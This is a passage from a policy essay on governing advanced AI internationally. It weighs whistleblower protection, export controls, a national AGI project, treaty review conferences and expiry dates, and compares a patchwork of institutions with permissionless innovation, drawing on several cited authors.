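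| Whistleblower protection | Helps: staff can expose an attempted takeover | Helps: can reveal hidden chips and banned research | Helps: can reveal what companies leave out | Neutral: depends on national courts |
| Export controls | Helps an allied project; harms one that China is to join | Both: fewer places to hide chips, but China is less likely to sign | Neutral: domestic rules apply anyway | Harms: pushes countries into rival blocs |
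| National AGI project | Both: one owner to bargain with, but less reason to share | Harms: the government would have to halt its own project | Harms: the regulator becomes a competitor | Harms: puts the main work behind military secrecy |

The first five steps don't obviously harm any end state, but they can still go wrong. If companies expect punishment for every incident they report, they may stop looking for incidents. The US and China may also agree on a channel without setting it up. In November, about two months after the presidents agreed on a channel, Bessent still listed a direct channel for serious incidents among the aims of the coming talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

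Whistleblower protection does little for an engineer whose own government runs a secret project. Scher and colleagues therefore want treaty members to offer asylum to whistleblowers. They cite a 1992 US law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

### Export controls

Export controls suit a single project run by the United States and its allies, because such a project would need to keep the chip supply in its members' hands. They are much less suitable for a regime that needs China to take part. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a dilemma for Western governments, which want both to deprive China of critical technology and to give it a reason to behave responsibly. It warns that China might respond to containment by forming its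 own AI alliances. Controls also help the United States stay ahead, which makes a cap harder to negotiate.

Suppose a compute regime works only if China joins and inspectors can find the chips. In an invented example without export controls, China has a 20 per cent chance of joining and the inspectors then have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, so the regime has a 10 per cent chance of working. Controls might raise the inspectors' chance to 75 per cent by keeping chips in fewer places. The overall chance would then fall to 9 per cent if controls also cut China's chance of joining to 12 per cent, but rise to about 11 per cent if they cut it only to 15 per cent. Whatever the numbers, controls help this regime only if they raise the inspectors' chance of success by a larger factor than they reduce China's chance of joining.

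Washington could reduce the conflict by saying what would end the controls, for instance by offering chips in return for inspections. The draft treaty similarly lets members trade AI chips with each other. An offer of chips will lose value as China makes more of its own. Scher and colleagues recommend both hotlines with China and keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, but excluding China from that group would make the hotlines less useful.

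### A national AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the American government would inevitably bar private companies from building transformative AI. He expected it to then put trillions of dollars into its own "AGI Manhattan Project", perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028.

Such a project might make an international one easier to set up. The government could bring it into a treaty without bargaining with shareholders, and the project would already have secure sites and staff with security clearances. Allies could then buy in.

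But the government would also have less reason to let them in once it was ahead, as the atomic talks of 1946 suggest. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever builds transformative AI.

A national project would also make verified limits harder to achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the political obstacles are more manageable while companies do most of the research. Governments may be willing to let an outside body monitor their companies, because this reassures other countries and keeps the monitoring out of domestic politics. They have been much less willing to let outsiders monitor their military programmes.

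The order of events therefore matters. The United States committed to sharing Intelsat before the system existed. A law founding a national AGI project could do the same by reserving shares and votes for other countries from the first day. Without such a commitment, a national project probably makes an international one less likely. Winter and Bullock hope that better preparation would make a rushed national project less likely, and would improve the results if the government started one anyway.

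### Ways to keep a step reversible

An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators renew it, so it matters most where they rarely act. The US Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, so a temporary American rule may well lapse even if it works, and a permanent one may stay even if it is obsolete. Legislators should therefore ask which mistake would be worse. Expiry dates suit research bans better than chip registers, because keeping a ban for decades too long could do much more harm than losing track of some chips when a register lapses by accident.

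The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Review conferences make members re-examine a treaty regularly without putting its existence in doubt. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no end date but requires a conference every three years, compared with every five under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years and 243-fold in five. Scher and colleagues accept that even three years may be too long, and the treaty's technical body could adjust definitions and methods between conferences.

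A conference can also meet without changing much. Members have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and reviews of the biological weapons treaty have mostly added voluntary measures.

An interim agreement goes further, because its members promise to negotiate a replacement. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that international institutions often reflect the balance of power at their creation and become more contested as that balance shifts, and the promise addresses this weakness. But it would probably protect other countries much less after AGI than Intelsat's promise did after 1964.

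Ending a rule can't reverse everything that happened while it was in force. A government that has told its rival where its data centres are can't take that information back, and the models a national project has trained will still exist after the project ends. Before calling a step temporary, governments should ask what would remain after it ended.

### What waiting gives up

Some options disappear while governments prepare. Suppose that every year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and training efficiency triples. After three years, a hidden 1 per cent of the stock could do the equivalent of 8 × 27 = 216 times as much training as a hidden 1 per cent today.

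This is a strong objection to preparation alone. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can support the modest measures and keep campaigning for more. They can, but legislators have limited time and may treat the modest measures as the whole answer. Winter and Bullock also worry that early regulation would be hard to undo, but the absence of regulation can be hard to undo too, because companies invest on the assumption that regulation will stay absent and then have more to lose from a change.

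Governments may also build the wrong capacity. An agency trained to read safety reports from five American companies could help regulate private competition, but it would know little about finding chips in a Chinese warehouse. Nuclear inspectors used to checking declared sites similarly missed Iraq's secret programme. Chip tracking and pilot inspections would reduce this risk if the eventual regime governs compute, but each added skill costs money and needs scarce experts.

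The new staff also need some independence. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often regulated technology. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff there.

Temporary bodies can last much longer than planned. GATT, for example, lasted 47 years. Their staff want to keep their jobs, and governments get used to the arrangement. An interim inspectorate for AI might survive with powers too weak to stop anyone, and its existence could become an argument against creating a stronger one.

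### A patchwork, or no regime at all

The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to end up as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. They would share four main jobs: establishing the scientific facts, setting standards, spreading the benefits and protecting collective security. Its main argument is that different jobs need different members, and that countries can agree on norms or exchange information long before they could ratify a treaty. During the Cold War, for example, the two sides set up a hotline and invited observers to military exercises.

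A patchwork of governing bodies leaves gaps and duplicates work, and countries can choose the body that suits them or create a rival one. The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a warning that disagreement among major powers can badly fragment governance.

The Endowment's March 2024 prediction of a patchwork has held up well so far, because the international institutions created since then are separate panels, dialogues and channels. But a patchwork can include a strict treaty. Climate governance, the Endowment's example, includes the Montreal Protocol, which has binding limits. If governments expect a patchwork, they should at least use the same definition of an incident and the same units for counting chips, so that a stricter body could later build on the separate institutions.

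Some people, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, favour "permissionless innovation" over a patchwork or anything stricter. Under this approach, governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters can point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept a clean source of energy too expensive and led to many deaths from air pollution.

Winter and Bullock answer that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that AI may have military uses of similar importance. The comparison is fair for some systems, but one can expect AI to be very powerful and still think it safer for many competing groups to control it than for a government to do so. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants developers to speed up technologies that favour defence so that nobody needs to centralise AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would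 always arrive in time, and cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack stays cheaper than defence.

People who favour competition would mark the table of steps differently. They might count chip tracking as a harm, because a chip register makes it easier for a government to control who uses chips. They could more easily accept whistleblower protection, which gives courts and customers better information. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would have private bodies oversee developers, and would rely on private governance at least as much as on government. His plan still includes a competent public office to license those bodies, and that office would need some of the experts Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.
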